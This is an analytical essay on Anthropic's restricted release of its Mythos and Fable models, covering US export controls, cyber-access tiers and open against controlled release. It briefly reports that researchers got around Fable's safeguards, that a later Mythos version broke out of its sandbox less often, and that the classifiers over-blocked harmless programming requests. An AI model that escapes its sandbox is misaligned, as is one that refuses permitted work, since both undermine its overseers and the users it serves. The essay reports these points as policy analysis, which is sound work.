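Anthropic announced the first Mythos model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the restricted programme the company set up instead. The programme's 11 outside launch partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for this.

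On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health services. A week later it released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had no such barrier for cybersecurity work and was available only to Glasswing partners.

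Three days later, on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both versions. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

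The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument in reply, saying the method exposed only minor abilities that weaker models also had. In *Why US has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos*, Sharma reports that White House adviser David Sacks said officials acted reluctantly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government's letter was not public, so outsiders had to rely on accounts from people with a stake in the dispute.

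Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that, in Anthropic's tests, several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If so, most of what the order withheld was available elsewhere to a determined attacker. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and a government that took the capability-based view would not have considered them decisive.

Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a stricter classifier. The classifier blocked the disputed method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests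 more often.

Access has widened since then, though unevenly. In September Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which excluded British testers. In October it replaced Glasswing with a programme that people can apply to join. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to all users and opened Mythos 5.2 to applicants in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block about 55% fewer requests than the previous version's. This time UK AISI tested the underlying model before its release.

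### Who chose the trusted users?

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | Who chose them | Stated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11 launch partners and over 40 others | Anthropic | they build or maintain critical software |
| 2 June | about 150 more | Anthropic, after talks with partners and the US government | a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic |
| 26 June | American organisations on a list | the Commerce Secretary | appropriate safeguards |
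| September | a set of American organisations | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government | vetted work in cybersecurity or life sciences |
| From October | successful applicants in three cybersecurity tiers | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | proof of identity, suitable work and secure accounts |

The criteria for access have become clearer. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the June partners could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people at risk is a sensible basis for deciding who gets access first, but an outsider could not use it to work out why Anthropic chose one hospital supplier over another. The October programme publishes its requirements, so applicants at least know what to send.

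Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating attacks and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government identity document and a paid plan, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test their defences, and only organisations qualify. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and payments between banks. The US government helps review every applicant for this tier, and there is no target date for an answer.

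An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These rules make it harder for criminals to pose as a security company, but they also make it harder for honest newcomers to qualify, especially where certificates are expensive or rare.

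Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, which helps if they sent the wrong document. But the programme's rules don't mention an appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. NAIRR at least publishes its compute awards, so outsiders can examine its choices.

Anthropic also decides who may sell services based on Mythos. An approved firm needs separate permission for each service it offers to clients, and cannot yet sell a product that lets customers ask the model their own questions. Other firms can apply to Anthropic to offer limited products, but Anthropic competes with them through Claude Security, which scans customers' code with Mythos.

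### What did everyone else lose?

The classifiers had little effect on most users. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that they intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on one test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

That average is misleading for people in the restricted fields. If 4% of users were biologists or security testers and the classifiers interrupted every one of their sessions, the average across all users would still be about 4%. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would pass questions in these fields to an older model. Anthropic had promoted the new model partly for its ability to help with drug discovery.

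In a test by Anthropic, a security tester's access tier greatly affected what Claude could complete. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten hacking exercises five times each. The safeguards for ordinary users stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, the model completed four. With Red Team Access, it met no blocks and completed 34.

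The exercises involved planning and carrying out attacks, so the low score for Defense Access means the safeguards were working as intended. But an independent researcher trying to show that a company's network is vulnerable would need help that only organisations can get. Such researchers sometimes find problems that a company would rather not hear about, but the rules require a tester in the Red Team tier to have permission from whoever controls the system.

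Early partners also had months to repair their own software. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source projects between April and October. About 96% of the total came from the partners' own systems. The many users of the partners' software also benefited, but a small company with its own ageing code had to wait.

Those who waited did get a cheaper model that finds more flaws. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for the first Mythos model, though the early partners had credits to offset some of the higher price.

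### Does a head start for defenders protect everyone?

Controlled release is unusually well suited to cybersecurity because when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not they can use Mythos. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and that some might release them without safeguards. That would leave some months to repair widely used software first. In the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, independent developer Willison (2026) called the restriction necessary for this reason.

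Fixing most of the flaws may still leave a program easy to attack. Suppose that defenders use their head start to repair 60% of the flaws in a program before attackers get a similar model. (This figure is invented, and the flaws are independent.) If an attacker needs only one of five flaws to break in, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

If the attacker has to combine three particular flaws, the chance that all three remain is

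0.4³ ≈ 6%.

A head start therefore helps most with systems that attackers cannot break into through a single flaw. These systems tend to belong to organisations that already take security seriously.

Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser supports both the value of early access and this limit. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each round of scanning with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler flaws. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures. An attacker with the newer model could have found flaws that defenders with the older one had missed, so defenders need early access to each new generation.

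They also need people to deal with what it finds. By June, Anthropic believed that the main bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing flaws. Many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers, who could not act on thousands of reports even if they had free access to the model. In August the company announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Public money could also pay maintainers to make repairs, and would not depend on one company's generosity.

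The argument for giving trusted people early access is weaker in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a laboratory that learns of a new biological threat may need months or years to develop a vaccine. Early access could still help trusted scientists do that work faster, but it would not by itself protect the public as a software update does.

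### Advantages for large firms and one state

The first Glasswing partners included several of the world's most powerful technology companies. Nolan (2026) described the partners at the launch as "Big Tech and cybersecurity firms". It made sense to include these companies because billions of people use their software, but they also gained early experience with a model that their smaller competitors could not use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to the model through their clouds, so the restricted release strengthened the firms that already dominate the cloud market.

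Some of the same firms are helping to write the rules. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily someone could discover it. The first criterion is a marginal-risk test. The firms have the expertise to apply it, but they could agree on a threshold that suits the models they sell, and no public body makes the final decision.

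The export order showed that the US government could decide who used a private company's model, even abroad. Canada's government gained access to Mythos earlier in June, then lost it with everyone else (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). The European Commission took the order as a sign that Europe needs more technological independence. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*). His company would gain customers if other countries stopped relying on American models, but the point about dependence is still correct.

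Controlled release makes this kind of intervention easy, because the model stays on machines a government can reach. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped American export restrictions, since nobody can contain them once they are public. The US government could therefore cut the world off from one of the country's most closely guarded models in an evening, while anyone could still download Chinese models. A foreign hospital that wanted reliable service would have had a reason to choose a Chinese model, even if it was less capable and had weaker safeguards.

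Anthropic objected to how the government used this power, not to the power itself. It wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. Such a process would make abuse harder, but it would still be American, so foreign users would have no vote on the law and perhaps no right to challenge a decision in court.

### What harm have open models done?

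On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. The centre believed that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

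Lower costs can cause a great deal of harm even when, as in this finding, attackers only do things that skilled hackers could already do. Suppose that each attempt to break into a company has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can afford ten attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to a tenth, the same budget pays for 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A marginal-risk test that covers only new abilities would miss this increase and rate the risk as low.

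The resold accounts show that keeping weights private does not keep every criminal out. A provider can close an account when it notices misuse, although criminals who lose one stolen account may buy another. It cannot see what someone does with a downloaded model. To compare the two kinds of release fairly, researchers would need to know how many attacks used each kind of model and how many would have happened anyway.

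The centre's conclusion about good practice suggests a remedy that doesn't restrict access to AI. Installing updates promptly and protecting accounts with a second form of identification would stop many ordinary attacks, whichever model the attacker used. Small firms and local hospitals often lack the staff to do this well. Public spending on their security would reduce the harm from open models without giving companies or officials more control over who may use AI.

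This evidence does not settle what would happen if someone published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos. The current attacks mostly exploit weaknesses that defenders know how to fix. Mythos can find flaws that nobody knows about, and good practice offers less protection against those. UK AISI cited estimates in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so controlled release may provide only a delay of that length.

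### Four ways to control a release

| Design | What it can achieve | Who usually decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | time to find and fix problems before more people get the model | the developer | the delay is useless if nobody uses it to prepare |
| Identity checks | a barrier to criminals and a way to trace misuse | the developer | criminals can buy or steal approved accounts |
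| Researcher access | outside scrutiny of a model that is not public | the developer | the developer can leave out its critics |
| Independent selection panel | decisions by people who do not sell the model | a public or joint body | it may be slow or come under political pressure |

**Staged release** is the oldest of these. In 2019, OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse before each step. Access to Mythos instead widened from about 50 organisations to about 200, and then to applicants in general. In both cases the developer could stop if something went wrong. Staging would disperse power more reliably if the developer published in advance what would trigger the next stage, because otherwise a temporary restriction can last as long as it is profitable.

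Identity checks can give access to far more people than a list of invited partners can. They mainly disadvantage people who lack documents or a registered business, or who don't want to tell an American company about their work. Anthropic also requires most members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. This protects the public from some attacks, but a firm investigating a weakness in its own product may not want its AI supplier to keep a record. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a partial solution, in which companies store the data on cloud machines they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves.

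**Researcher access** is for studying a model, not just using it. Sending researchers copies of the weights risks a leak, as happened with LLaMA. If they examine the model on the developer's machines instead, the developer can see what they do. A public laboratory could host the model and keep their work private from the developer, but its security would have to be good enough for the developer to trust it with the weights.

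**An independent selection panel** would do the most to separate safety from commercial and political interests. It could publish its criteria, reserve places for small organisations and poorer countries, and hear appeals. But it could not review every applicant. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need advanced AI for cybersecurity. If two reviewers each spent an hour on every application, at $100 an hour, reviewing 200,000 applications would cost $40 million, four times the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre.

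A cheaper arrangement would leave routine identity checks to companies and give the panel the hard cases. The panel would decide who gets access to the most dangerous abilities, hear appeals from the lower tiers and check a random sample of the companies' decisions for bias. At the same rates, reviewing 2,000 such cases a year would cost $400,000, plus staff and secure offices. Public funding would make the panel independent of the companies, but only a law or a binding agreement could make them follow its decisions.

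The panel would also need protection from the government that paid for it. If Commerce officials could replace the panel's list of approved users with their own, as they did with Anthropic's in June, an appeal to the panel would achieve little. Several governments could share the funding and appoint members for fixed terms, so that no one government could dismiss them all. Even then, the panel could not restore access that the US government had lawfully forbidden, so countries that needed a guaranteed service would have to keep an open-weight model in reserve.
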